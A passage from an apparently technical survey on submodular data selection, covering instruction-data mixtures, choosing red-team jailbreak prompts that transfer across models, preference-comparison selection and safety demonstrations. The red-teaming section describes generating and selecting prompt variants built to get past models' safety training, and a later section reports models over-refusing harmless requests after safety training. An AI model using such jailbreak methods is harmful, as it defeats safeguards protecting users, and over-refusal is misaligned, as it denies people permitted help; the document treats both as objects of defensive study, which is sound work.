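| Facility location | 0.554 |
| Random | 0.549 |
| LESS | 0.548 |
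| CRAIG | 0.452 |
| All 50,000 examples | 0.548 |

The first three rows use scores from compute-intensive measurements that were unavailable to the other methods. With EL2N, a score based on the model's errors that takes much less compute, the learned mixture reached 0.597, while equal quotas and choosing the top scores overall both reached 0.567.

Much of the benefit in the table comes from having quotas, as it did for image classes. Equal quotas improved on ranking alone by 0.063, and the learned mixture added another 0.028. Equal quotas may have scored higher partly because the measure of success gives all eight domains the same weight. In tests with different budgets, the learned mixture did much worse than equal quotas at 500 examples (0.601 against 0.666), and the two didn't differ by a statistically significant amount at 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000.

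Zhang and colleagues offer one reason why methods based on gradients or similarity may choose a poor mixture. They measured how the examples in 3,000 pairs affected each other's value in training. The similarity of two examples' gradients predicted this effect well within a domain, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but across domains the correlation was 0.02. If this holds more widely, a gradient-based objective can help identify redundant mathematics problems, but it provides almost no information about how mathematics problems and dialogues combine.

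### Did a higher value mean a better model?

Chang and colleagues used a general log-determinant measure to compare the diversity of eight selections of the same size from the same pool. In their figures, more diverse selections tended to lead to higher average Qwen2-7B scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. However, the most diverse selection, from a method based on determinantal point processes, measured 31.1 and led to a score of 57.0, while SPICE's measured 22.0 and led to a score of 58.0.

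A more exact objective didn't help either. When Zhao and colleagues computed the similarity penalty from full gradients instead of compressed ones, the MMLU score fell to 45.1, below every compressed version they tried. They suggest that full gradients are nearly all perpendicular to one another, so the penalty vanishes and only the relevance ranking remains. That can't be the whole explanation, because random compression preserves the angles between gradients on average.

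The objective's value was not useful for comparing selections of different sizes. A monotone objective is always highest for the full pool, yet Qwen2-7B scored 1.6 points lower after training on the full pool than after training on the 10% that SPICE selected. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on the full pool, which also has the highest possible facility-location value, did no better than training on 1,000 random examples. A developer can use such an objective to compare selections of equal size, but has to train models to find out how large the selection should be and whether it beats a random one.

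## Red-team prompts and safety training data

A *red-team prompt* is a request meant to make a language model misbehave, for example by giving instructions for a crime. Developers use these prompts to find a model's failures before its users do. Automated tools can write thousands of them, many nearly identical, and it takes time and money to run them all on every new version of a model and check the answers. A smaller set saves both, but it should still expose as many different failures as possible.

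### Counting distinct failures

Suppose a tester has run five prompts on a model and can keep only two for testing later versions. The model failed in six different ways:

| Prompt | Failures triggered | Number | New failures after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking the prompts by the number of failures each triggers selects A and either B or C, which together trigger four failures. Greedy selection takes A and then E, which together trigger all six. A random pair triggers 4.3 on average, so ranking does slightly worse than choosing at random.

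The objective here is the number of failures that at least one selected prompt triggers. This is a coverage function, with failures in place of topics, so greedy selection has the 63% guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the tester gives serious failures more weight.

A model's answer to the same prompt often varies, so a prompt may trigger a failure only sometimes. The tester can then maximise the expected number of distinct failures. This is an average of coverage functions, one for each way the answers could turn out, so it also has diminishing returns. If two prompts each trigger the same failure half the time, independently of each other, the first adds 0.5 to the expected number and the second adds 0.25.

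Someone must decide when two bad answers count as the same failure. If every bad answer counts as a new failure, the objective is modular and near-copies earn full credit. If a whole category such as fraud counts as one failure, a single fraud prompt covers it and further fraud prompts add no value.

### Jailbreak Distillation

A tester can count failures only on existing models, but usually wants the prompts for testing other models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, studied whether prompts selected using one set of models also cause failures in others. They took 200 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and used automated tools to write many variants of each that were designed to get past a model's safety training. They ran these variants on four development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, used the results to select 500 variants, and tested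 those on ten other models. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

They compared four selection rules:

- *RandomSelection* ignores the results.
- *RankBySuccess* scores each variant by how many of the four development models it broke, and keeps the 500 with the highest scores. This objective is modular.
- *BestPerGoal* goes through the 200 requests in turn. For each request, it adds the variant that breaks the most development models not yet broken by earlier picks for that request. It repeats this until it has 500 variants. This rewards coverage of pairs, each made up of a request and a model.
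- *CombinedSelection* first takes the most successful variant of each request, then fills the other 300 places by fixed score.

Each variant belongs to one request, so BestPerGoal's objective splits into separate problems, one per request, as the naive Bayes objective did under class quotas. When selecting two or three variants per request, the greedy method reaches at least 70% of the best coverage possible under the same quotas.

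The results on the ten other models were:

| Selection rule | Successful prompts | Requests with at least one success | Requests included | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomSelection | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% | 86.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% | 75.6% |

The first two columns are averages over the models. RankBySuccess raised the success rate by 29 percentage points over random selection but exposed failures on almost the same number of requests. It left out 45 of the 200 requests and filled their places with more variants of the others. BestPerGoal exposed failures on about 37 more requests per model than RankBySuccess.

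BestPerGoal's prompts succeeded less often, perhaps partly because some of its picks are arbitrary. Once the selected variants of a request have broken all four development models, every further variant has a gain of zero. CombinedSelection uses fixed scores for its later picks, and its success rate was only 1.5 points below that of RankBySuccess.

The last column shows how often the benchmark could separate two models with confidence. Random selection did best on this measure, because when a set of prompts breaks nearly every model, the scores are too close together to rank the models. A developer who wants to find failures and one who wants to rank models may therefore need different sets of prompts.

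Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that were whole conversations. Random selection exposed failures on 59.5% of requests. RankBySuccess, which uses fixed scores, did better than random this time, at 76.1%, but the coverage rule, BestPerGoal, still did best, at 85.5%.

### What the 63% leaves out

The loss from greedy selection is often small. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which chooses a few benchmarks to predict a model's results on others, found that greedy selection under the facility location objective reached at least 96% of the optimal value on every data split. For safety testing, the objective's omissions matter more than this loss.

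A selection can have a high total and still leave a category untested. Suppose a developer knows of 60 failures involving fraud, 35 involving privacy and 5 involving weapons. A selection that triggers all the fraud and privacy failures covers 95% of the total but none of the weapons failures. The theorem guarantees that greedy selection will cover at least part of a category only if that category has more than about 37% of the total weight and the best selection covers nearly everything. At most two categories can be that large. Giving weapons failures more weight makes greedy selection more likely to include them, but doesn't guarantee it.

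The objective also counts only known failures. If no prompt in the pool triggers a failure, or the judge doesn't detect it, covering 100% of the objective won't reveal it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues compared their conversation judge with three human experts, and it agreed with the majority on 98 of 100 conversations. But a judge can only assess answers to prompts that somebody thought to try, and the researchers say their benchmark can't replace red-teaming.

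Finally, the models being tested may differ from the development models. In a wider test of 13 models, ten failed more often than the development models did on average, which is good evidence that the prompts transfer to other models. Removing the Llama or Gemma models from the development set hardly changed the results for other models of the same family. However, one of the ten models in the main experiment was a version of Llama 3 that its developers had hardened against attacks. Only about 7% of the prompts selected by RankBySuccess (about 35 of 500) worked on it, which is too few to show much about where the model is weak.

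All the models in the study date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the prompts work on current models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues recommend adding new models and attacks and rebuilding the benchmark regularly. When they rebuilt it without any of the original prompts, the new version ranked the ten models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.82).

### Maximising the worst category

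A developer worried about untested categories could try to maximise the number of failures found in the least-tested one, but this objective isn't submodular, even if the count in each category is.

Suppose there are two categories, fraud and privacy, and each has one prompt that finds a failure. Selecting only the fraud prompt leaves the privacy count at zero, so the minimum of the two counts is still zero. Adding the privacy prompt raises it to one. The privacy prompt therefore adds nothing if picked first but adds one if picked after the fraud prompt. With ten categories and prompts that each test only one, the first nine picks all add nothing, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing them.

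Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, give an example in which greedy selection does have a basis for choosing, and chooses badly. In terms of prompts, it looks like this:

| Prompt | Fraud failures found | Privacy failures found |
|---|---|---|
| P | all 100 | none |
| Q | none | all 100 |
| R | number 1 | number 1 |
| S | number 2 | number 2 |

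The best selection of two is P and Q, which together find 100 failures in each category. Greedy selection starts with R or S, because either one raises the minimum across categories to one, while P or Q alone would leave it at zero. It then adds the other, for a minimum of two. If P and Q together found 1,000 failures in each category, greedy selection would reach 0.2% of the maximum.

Krause and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that stays within the budget can guarantee any positive share of the highest achievable minimum score across categories, even a share that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. For example, suppose a category scores one if any selected prompt tests it and zero otherwise. The minimum is then one if the selection tests every category and zero if it misses any. An algorithm that guaranteed any positive share of the maximum would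 have to find a selection that tests every category whenever one exists within the budget, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

### Robust selection with a larger budget

Krause and colleagues get around this by allowing more picks. Their algorithm, *SATURATE*, works as follows:

1. Choose a target c that every category should reach.
2. Cap each category's score at c, and take the average of the capped scores as the objective.
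3. Add prompts greedily until the average equals c, which happens only when every category has reached c.
4. If this takes too many prompts, try a lower target. Otherwise, try a higher one.

Capping a monotone submodular score, or averaging several of them, preserves both properties. Progress in any category still below the target now counts immediately, so the first pick has a positive gain.

If the target in the example above is 100, P raises the average by 50, while R raises it by 1. The algorithm takes P and then Q, and both categories reach the target.

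For scores that are whole numbers, SATURATE's worst category does at least as well as that of the best selection of k prompts. It may need up to

1 + ln(the highest total score of any single prompt, added over all categories)

times as many prompts. In the example, this factor is 1 + ln 100, or about 5.6, so the guarantee allows 11 prompts instead of two, although the algorithm needed only two. Krause and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a substantially smaller factor.

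In their experiments, they held SATURATE to the original budget, which gives up the guarantee. One task was to choose rainfall measurement sites from 167 locations to reduce the uncertainty at the least certain location. SATURATE did far better than greedy selection on this worst-case measure, and its average uncertainty was comparable to that of a selection optimised for the average.

Later results are more mixed. In a satellite-selection problem, *Localized Distributional Robustness in Submodular Multi-Task Subset Selection* (2024) found that SATURATE did best on the worst single task but poorly when some tasks mattered more than others, and that it took much longer to run. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) studied how to choose people in a network to receive a message so that it spreads widely under several possible conditions, and found that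 plain greedy selection was competitive with SATURATE and took less time. None of these experiments used red-team prompts, so a developer would have to compare the methods on their own pool.

### Covering every known failure

If missing a known failure is unacceptable, it may be better to fix the coverage and let the number of prompts vary. *Greedy covering* keeps adding the prompt that triggers the most new failures until the selection triggers all of them. If no single prompt triggers more than m failures, this takes at most

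H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

times the smallest possible number of prompts. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) uses the general form of this bound to place sensors that detect attacks on control systems.

When greedy covering adds a prompt that triggers j new failures, the proof gives each of those failures a weight of 1/j. The weights from each prompt sum to 1, so the total weight equals the number of prompts used.

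Suppose a prompt in the smallest covering set triggers m failures. Just before greedy covering reaches the first of these, the prompt would add m new failures, so the prompt that greedy covering picks must add at least m. The first failure is therefore charged at most 1/m. By the same argument, the second is charged at most 1/(m − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. Together, the m failures are charged at most H(m). Since the prompts in the smallest covering set trigger every failure, greedy covering uses at most H(m) times as many prompts as that set.

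H(m) is at most 1 + ln m, so it grows slowly:

| Most failures triggered by one prompt | Bound on the number of prompts, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 5.2 times |
| 1,000 | 7.5 times |

In the pool of five prompts, greedy covering picks A and E, which is the smallest possible number of prompts. Feige's 1998 paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much below the logarithm of the number of things to cover.

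A developer can also set a separate requirement for each category, such as at least five distinct failures in fraud and at least ten in weapons. Capping each count at its requirement and adding up the capped counts gives a submodular objective, so the bound for greedy covering still holds. If each prompt belongs to only one category, the developer can simply run greedy selection separately within each.

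### Choosing preference comparisons

Once developers know how a model fails, they can train it to behave better. In one common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, for example the less harmful one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

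The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a reward r. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If rewards are linear in the answers' features, a comparison adds p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the information matrix, where z is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Developers can choose comparisons to maximise the log-determinant of the summed matrix, the objective described earlier for instruction tuning. This objective is monotone and submodular as long as p is fixed and the sum starts from the identity matrix.

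The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to close comparisons. It is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one is 99% likely to win, so the second comparison counts for 4% as much. But p depends on the rewards that the developer is trying to learn. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses estimated rewards and chooses which annotators to ask as well as which comparisons. It notes that simpler designs, which leave out this factor, aren't guaranteed to be optimal. With estimated rewards, the 63% guarantee applies to the estimated objective, which gives almost no weight to a comparison that the current reward model is confidently wrong about.

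Large reward models raise another problem, because their rewards aren't linear in fixed features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the determinant only to the last layer, which is linear. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds that these designs mainly give worst-case guarantees and don't adapt to a particular problem's difficulty.

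Other methods choose the comparison whose label has the highest mutual information with the reward model's parameters, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes. This mutual information is the BALD score applied to comparisons, so scoring each comparison separately and taking the highest-scoring batch can again select near-copies.

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of human annotators, and an active selection rule can worsen the effect of a judge's bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to medical questions by the same amount. In a random sample with equal numbers of both, these errors roughly cancel in what the reward model learns about length. If the selection rule picks mostly coding questions, the reward model learns to prefer long answers. *Optimal Design for Active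 Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses how active selection exposes errors that balance out under the original distribution.

### Comparisons chosen during training

Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons between the model's own latest answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection for this kind of training on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule first kept the prompts where the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's own implied rewards.

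The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs on harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction following, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. Random selection reduced the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

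This is weak evidence against the information objectives. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which ranks pairs by fixed scores and doesn't account for overlap. It also prefers pairs with a large difference in implied reward, whereas p(1 − p) is highest for pairs with a small one. They say diversity-based methods still need to be tested. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) report that a different rule, which uses the language model being trained as the reward model, outperformed existing selection methods on several models and preference datasets.

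The experiments also show that a high score from a judge can mean little. With a weak judge, the trained model's answers often beat the original model's more than 90% of the time, while the trained model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues present DOTA, a method designed to save computation rather than annotators' time. Earlier methods generated answers to every question in the pool and then discarded most of the comparisons, which reduced the computation for training but not for generation. DOTA selects questions first and generates answers only for those.

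DOTA scores a comparison by the estimated size of its gradient. A large gradient suggests that the model hasn't yet learned the preference. A comparison with an obvious winner has little value if the model already prefers that answer. Computing the exact gradient size would require running both the current model and a fixed reference model that keeps training from drifting too far, but DOTA's approximation needs only one pass through the current model.

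DOTA reduced total computation by a factor of three across 13 tasks on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Qwen models, without making training less effective. However, gradient size on its own is a fixed score, so it can favour near-copies and wrongly labelled comparisons.

### Returns from safety demonstrations

Developers can also train a model on *safety demonstrations*, which pair a harmful request with a safe answer, often a refusal. These examples matter even for models that already behave safely, because fine-tuning them on ordinary, harmless data can weaken their safety training.

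In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety demonstrations help. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of demonstrations from a pool of 2,483, and scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). They compared selecting demonstrations at random with taking equal numbers of refusals from each category of harm, and with taking the examples closest to the centre of each category.

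| Demonstrations | Random | Balanced refusals | Closest to centre | Reduction per 50 further random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

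With random selection, the gains grow at first and then shrink. Under a submodular objective, the average gain from one more random example cannot rise as the selection grows, so this early growth is evidence against submodularity. Some of it could be noise, since the figures for 50 to 150 examples have margins of error between 0.06 and 0.11. But attacks from a separate benchmark show a similar pattern, with their success rate falling from about 58% to 51% after the first 50 demonstrations and to 39% after the next 50. The model may need several demonstrations together before its behaviour changes much.

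Balanced refusals worked better than random selection at every size, though the difference was small from 350 examples on. 150 balanced refusals reduced the harm score about as much as 205 random examples would, assuming the score falls steadily between the measured sizes. Part of this gain came from using only refusals, since balancing the categories without that restriction gave a score of 1.32 at 150 examples. Choosing the most central examples worked well up to 150 but did worse than random selection from 350 on, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

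### When more safety data makes the model worse

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect harm score but be useless. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose noticeably as they added safety demonstrations. Going from 500 to 1,000 random examples improved the harm score by only 0.07, so even a small rise in over-refusal could outweigh the benefit.

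Other studies also found that safety training led models to refuse harmless prompts. After safety training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests to locate things in images. The model's refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on one set of such requests, and from 15.3% to 24.7% on a separate test of harmless requests.

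Adding safety examples doesn't always make a model refuse more safe requests. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), these refusals stayed fairly stable in most models as the number of examples grew. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, the safest model tested, which started refusing many more safe requests after 2,000 examples and refused more than 20% of them near 4,000.

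An objective of safety minus a penalty for over-refusal can therefore fall when the developer adds an example. The table above suggests that it isn't submodular either, because the first 50 examples helped less than the next 50. If so, neither the 63% guarantee nor the 37% guarantee of random greedy applies, and the developer has to train models with different numbers of demonstrations and compare them. Stopping as soon as the gains look small could also be a mistake, since later gains can be larger.

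Changing the content of safety examples can help more than changing their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 to 2,048 safety examples and found that, at every size, models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on statements of refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes that developers also add harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones to training data. These prompts are useful for testing too. If a tester counts refusing a harmless request as another kind of failure, greedy covering will select prompts that reveal excessive caution as well as prompts that reveal harm.

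## Examples that help only in combination

When Pham and colleagues added safety demonstrations at random, the second 50 improved the model more than the first 50. Under a submodular objective, this can't happen on average. It can happen when examples are *complementary*, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their individual values. Even very simple learning problems contain complementary examples.

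### One example from each side

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, which showed how fixed scores fail when the data contains duplicates, also studies a learner whose only input is a number between 0 and 1. The correct label is "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, and test inputs are spread evenly over the range. If all the training examples have the same label, the learner predicts that label everywhere and is right half the time. Once it has examples with both labels, it puts its boundary halfway between the highest "no" example and the lowest "yes" example.

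The value of a training example at 0.6 then depends heavily on what the developer has already selected:

| Already selected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after adding 0.6 | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 85% | 100% | 15 points |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 100% | 90% | −10 points |

The example adds nothing to accuracy on its own but adds 50 points after 0.4, because the learner can then draw a boundary. Accuracy is therefore not submodular. Accuracy isn't monotone either, because in the last row the new example moves a perfect boundary from 0.5 to 0.4.

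The *submodularity defect* measures how far an objective departs from diminishing returns. It is the largest amount by which any item's marginal gain grows when the selected set grows:

σ = max [f(T + x) − f(T)] − [f(S + x) − f(S)],

where S is contained in T and x is in neither. A submodular objective has a defect of zero.

The paper gives this learner a defect of 1/4, but by its own definition the defect is 1/2. The first and third rows of the table show a gain growing from 0 to 50 points. The paper's proof omits the empty selection and assumes that accuracy never falls. The defect can't exceed 1/2, because any selection with both labels gives at least 75% accuracy. Adding an example to such a selection therefore changes accuracy by at most 25 points in either direction, while adding one to any other selection raises it by 0 to 50.

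Greedy selection still does fairly well here. Its first pick is arbitrary because every example has zero gain on its own, but its second pick always comes from the other side of 0.5. Accuracy is then at least 75%, so greedy selection achieves at least half of the best possible improvement.

### Groups that need several examples

Greedy selection does much worse if a group of examples counts only once the selection contains r of them. The paper gets this objective by changing one detail of a coverage function:

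V(S) = total weight of the groups with at least r selected examples.

With r = 1, this is ordinary coverage. With r = 3 and a group of weight 10, successive examples from the group add 0, 0, 10 and then 0. The gain rises and then falls, so the objective is monotone but neither submodular nor supermodular. Its submodularity ratio is zero, because three examples that add nothing separately can add 10 together.

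Suppose a pool has 100 groups of ten examples, and a group adds its weight to the total value only once two of its examples are selected. One group has weight 100 and the others have weight 1. With a budget of two, the best selection is worth 100. In the first round of greedy selection, every example has zero gain, so the algorithm picks one at random. In the second round, it picks another example from the same group. Its average value is 1.99, or about 2% of the maximum.

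A developer who knows the groups and the value of r can avoid this by adding examples two at a time. Each pair then has a fixed value, and taking the most valuable pairs is optimal.

### Hidden thresholds

If groups need different numbers of examples and the developer doesn't know how many each group needs, no selection rule can guarantee a fixed share of the maximum. The paper proves this with k groups and a budget of k examples. Each group is good with probability 1/r, independently of the others, and a good group counts once the selection contains r of its examples. A bad group needs more than k examples, so it never counts. The developer can't tell whether a group is good or bad until they have selected r examples from it.

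For a budget of 10,000 and r = 100, about 100 of the 10,000 groups are good. Somebody who knew which groups were good could complete about 96 of them on average, because some draws contain fewer than 100. Somebody who didn't know could try 100 groups, of which one is good on average. Any rule therefore gets about 1% of what was possible. In general, this share is at most 4/r for budgets that are large enough relative to r. Since r can grow with the budget, the share can fall towards zero. More computing time doesn't help, because the developer doesn't know which groups are good.

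The theorem assumes that the developer learns about a group only by spending budget on it, as when a developer buys labels and sees the benefit only afterwards. The assumption fails if the developer can evaluate any subset without spending budget. In this example, 10,000 such evaluations, each on 100 examples from one group, would identify every good group. If the objective is model value, though, each evaluation requires a training run.

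Greedy selection can also succeed when an objective breaks both of the theorem's conditions. Suppose a course has 100 lessons, each with 100 candidate examples, only one of which is right. The objective counts how many lessons in a row, starting with the first, contain the right example and no other. Greedy selection finds the right example for the first lesson, then the second, and so on until it scores 100. The paper proves that on problems like this, methods that fix all their evaluations in advance, such as fixed scores, score at most 6 on average with the same number of evaluations.

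### What a small defect costs

If the defect is small, greedy selection keeps most of its guarantee. In the original proof, submodularity ensures that each of the k items in the best selection adds no more than its direct gain. With a defect of ε, an item may add up to ε more. The k direct gains therefore sum to at least the gap minus kε, and each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the gap, minus ε. After k rounds, greedy selection on a monotone objective has at least

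(1 − 1/e) × (OPT − kε).

Suppose the best 50 examples would raise accuracy by 20 points. With no defect, the guarantee is 63% of 20, or 12.6 points. With a defect of 0.1 points, kε is 5 and the guarantee falls to 63% of 15, or 9.5 points. With a defect of 0.4 points, kε is 20 and the guarantee falls to zero.

### Starting from a large random set

Developers often add examples to a training set they already have. The relevant defect then depends only on comparisons between selections that contain this starting set. For the learner with one boundary, the paper proves that a starting set of m random examples gives an average defect of at most 4/m.

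With m random examples, the nearest one on each side of 0.5 is on average about 1/m away. The boundary must lie between these two. If they are a distance d apart, the learner's error is at most d/2 whatever the developer adds, so a new example can raise or lower accuracy by at most d/2. Its gain can therefore grow by at most d, which averages about 2/m. All the random examples fall on one side with probability 2^(1−m), and the defect is then at most 1/2. Even including this case, the average defect is below 4/m, so the result still holds despite the mistake about the defect from an empty start.

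But the amount left to gain shrinks just as fast. The remaining error is half the difference between the two distances from 0.5, and the exact defect is the smaller of the two distances. Both average about 1/(2m), which is about half a percentage point with 100 starting examples. Complementarity has become small in absolute terms but is still large relative to the possible improvement. Subtracting kε from a maximum of about ε leaves no guarantee, even ignoring that accuracy isn't monotone.

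*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* identifies extending the result to other learners as an open problem. In a March 2026 talk on the paper, co-author Kumar Kshitij Patel described a version for "uniformly stable" learning algorithms, whose predictions change little when one training example changes.

The researchers looked for the same trend in two real tasks: logistic regression on a9a, a set of census records, and a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. For each pool size, they drew many nested pairs of training sets and an extra example, trained the models, and recorded the largest growth in the example's gain. This maximum fell as the pools grew.

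That is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the sampled training sets were subsets of the pool, while the theorem concerns sets that contain all of the starting examples. Larger pools also produced larger training sets, in which any one example matters less, so the measured defect could fall even if complementarity stayed as strong relative to the gains. A random sample can also miss rare combinations that would show larger growth. On MNIST, training lasted three passes in batches of 256, so a network with fewer than 256 examples took only three training steps. Some of the jumps on small sets may therefore come from undertrained networks.

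### Adding a submodular and a supermodular part

A developer who expects training examples to complement each other can build that into the objective. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) analyses objectives of the form f + g, where f is monotone and submodular and g is monotone and supermodular. One of its motivating cases is two training examples close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary, which describe the boundary much better together than either does alone.

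Their guarantee uses the curvature of f, written c_f, and a matching *supermodular curvature* for g:

c_g = 1 − min g({x}) / [g(V) − g(V − x)],

where V is the whole pool and the minimum runs over its items. This is the largest share of its final gain that an item lacks when it is alone. Greedy selection then reaches at least

(1 − e^(−(1 − c_g) c_f)) / c_f

of the maximum, or 1 − c_g when c_f is zero.

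| Supermodular curvature c_g | c_f = 0 | c_f = 0.5 | c_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the ordinary curvature bound. Bai and Bilmes also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − c_g unless P = NP.

The bottom row has no guarantee because, when examples help only in combination, the values of other selections may give no clue to the best one. Suppose the budget is ten and every selection of up to ten examples is worth nothing, except for one set of ten that is worth half a point. If each example beyond the tenth adds about a point, this objective is monotone and supermodular. But a pool of 1,000 contains far too many selections of ten to search for that set.

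A less extreme case adds the shop's topic coverage to its refund rule, which gave 1 point per message and 4 extra points for having A and C together. Coverage has a curvature of 1. Under the refund rule, C adds 1 point alone and 5 after the others, so c_g is 0.8 and the guarantee is 18%. With a budget of two, greedy selection takes A and then C, for the maximum total of 15.

To use the bound, the developer has to know f and g separately, and the guarantee depends on how they divide the objective. Moving the 1 point per message from the refund rule to the coverage part doesn't change the total or the greedy selection. But g then gives nothing for a single message, so c_g is 1 and the guarantee drops from 18% to zero. For a given division, computing both curvatures takes about two evaluations of each part per item in the pool.

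Some monotone objectives, such as thresholded coverage with r of at least two, can't be divided like this. Each example is worth zero on its own, so f would have to be zero for every selection. The whole objective would then have to be supermodular, which it isn't. Model accuracy has a similar problem, because a developer can measure only the total. The bound is therefore mainly useful for surrogate objectives written as a sum.

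### Measuring interactions in instruction data

Another approach is to measure how examples interact. Zhang and colleagues define the interaction between two training examples as the value of training on both, minus the sum of the values of training on each alone. In their pool of instructions, they found substantial complementarity between examples from different domains and redundancy between examples from the same domain.

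They also checked how well the values of single examples and the interactions between pairs predict the values of about 100 sets of three examples. Together these explained 90% of the variation, and including the interactions cut the average error from 0.014 to 0.004. This is good evidence that pairs matter, but weaker evidence about selections of 1,000 examples. Those contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so small three-way effects could add up.

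Zhang and colleagues also simulated buying bundles of training data at different prices. They compared a rule that added up the bundles' separate values, ignoring interactions, with their own mixture method.

| Share of the total price available | Separate values only | Mixture method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.197 | 0.229 | 0.236 |
| 20% | 0.146 | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| 25% | 0.137 | 0.249 | 0.250 |

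With a larger budget, the first rule bought data that trained a worse model. The cause may have been harmful interactions rather than missed complementarity, but the separate values did not reveal either. The test was small, with 15 bundles of 50 examples and ten random assignments of prices and values.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method's shortfall from the best selection grows at most in proportion to the number of examples selected and doesn't depend on the size of the pool. They describe the constants in this bound as pessimistic, so the bound is more useful for understanding how the shortfall scales than for estimating its size.

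### Why a flattening learning curve proves little

Models usually improve quickly with the first training examples and more slowly later. This slowdown doesn't show that the objective is submodular, even though it looks like diminishing returns.

Suppose half of a pool's examples belong to one group, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third, and so on. Each group is worth 1 point once the selection contains three of its examples. Representative samples then have these values:

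| Examples selected | Value | Examples needed for the latest point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 |
| 48 | 4 | 24 |
| 96 | 5 | 48 |

The curve flattens because later groups are rarer. But within every group, the first two examples add nothing and the third adds one point.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that neural networks learn in roughly this way, with a network either having a skill or lacking it, and needing some minimum number of examples to learn each one. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, their theory predicts that the total loss also falls smoothly as a power law. They tested this on 500 artificial tasks, in each of which the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The network failed at each task until it had about a certain amount of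 data, then succeeded, while the average loss fell smoothly.

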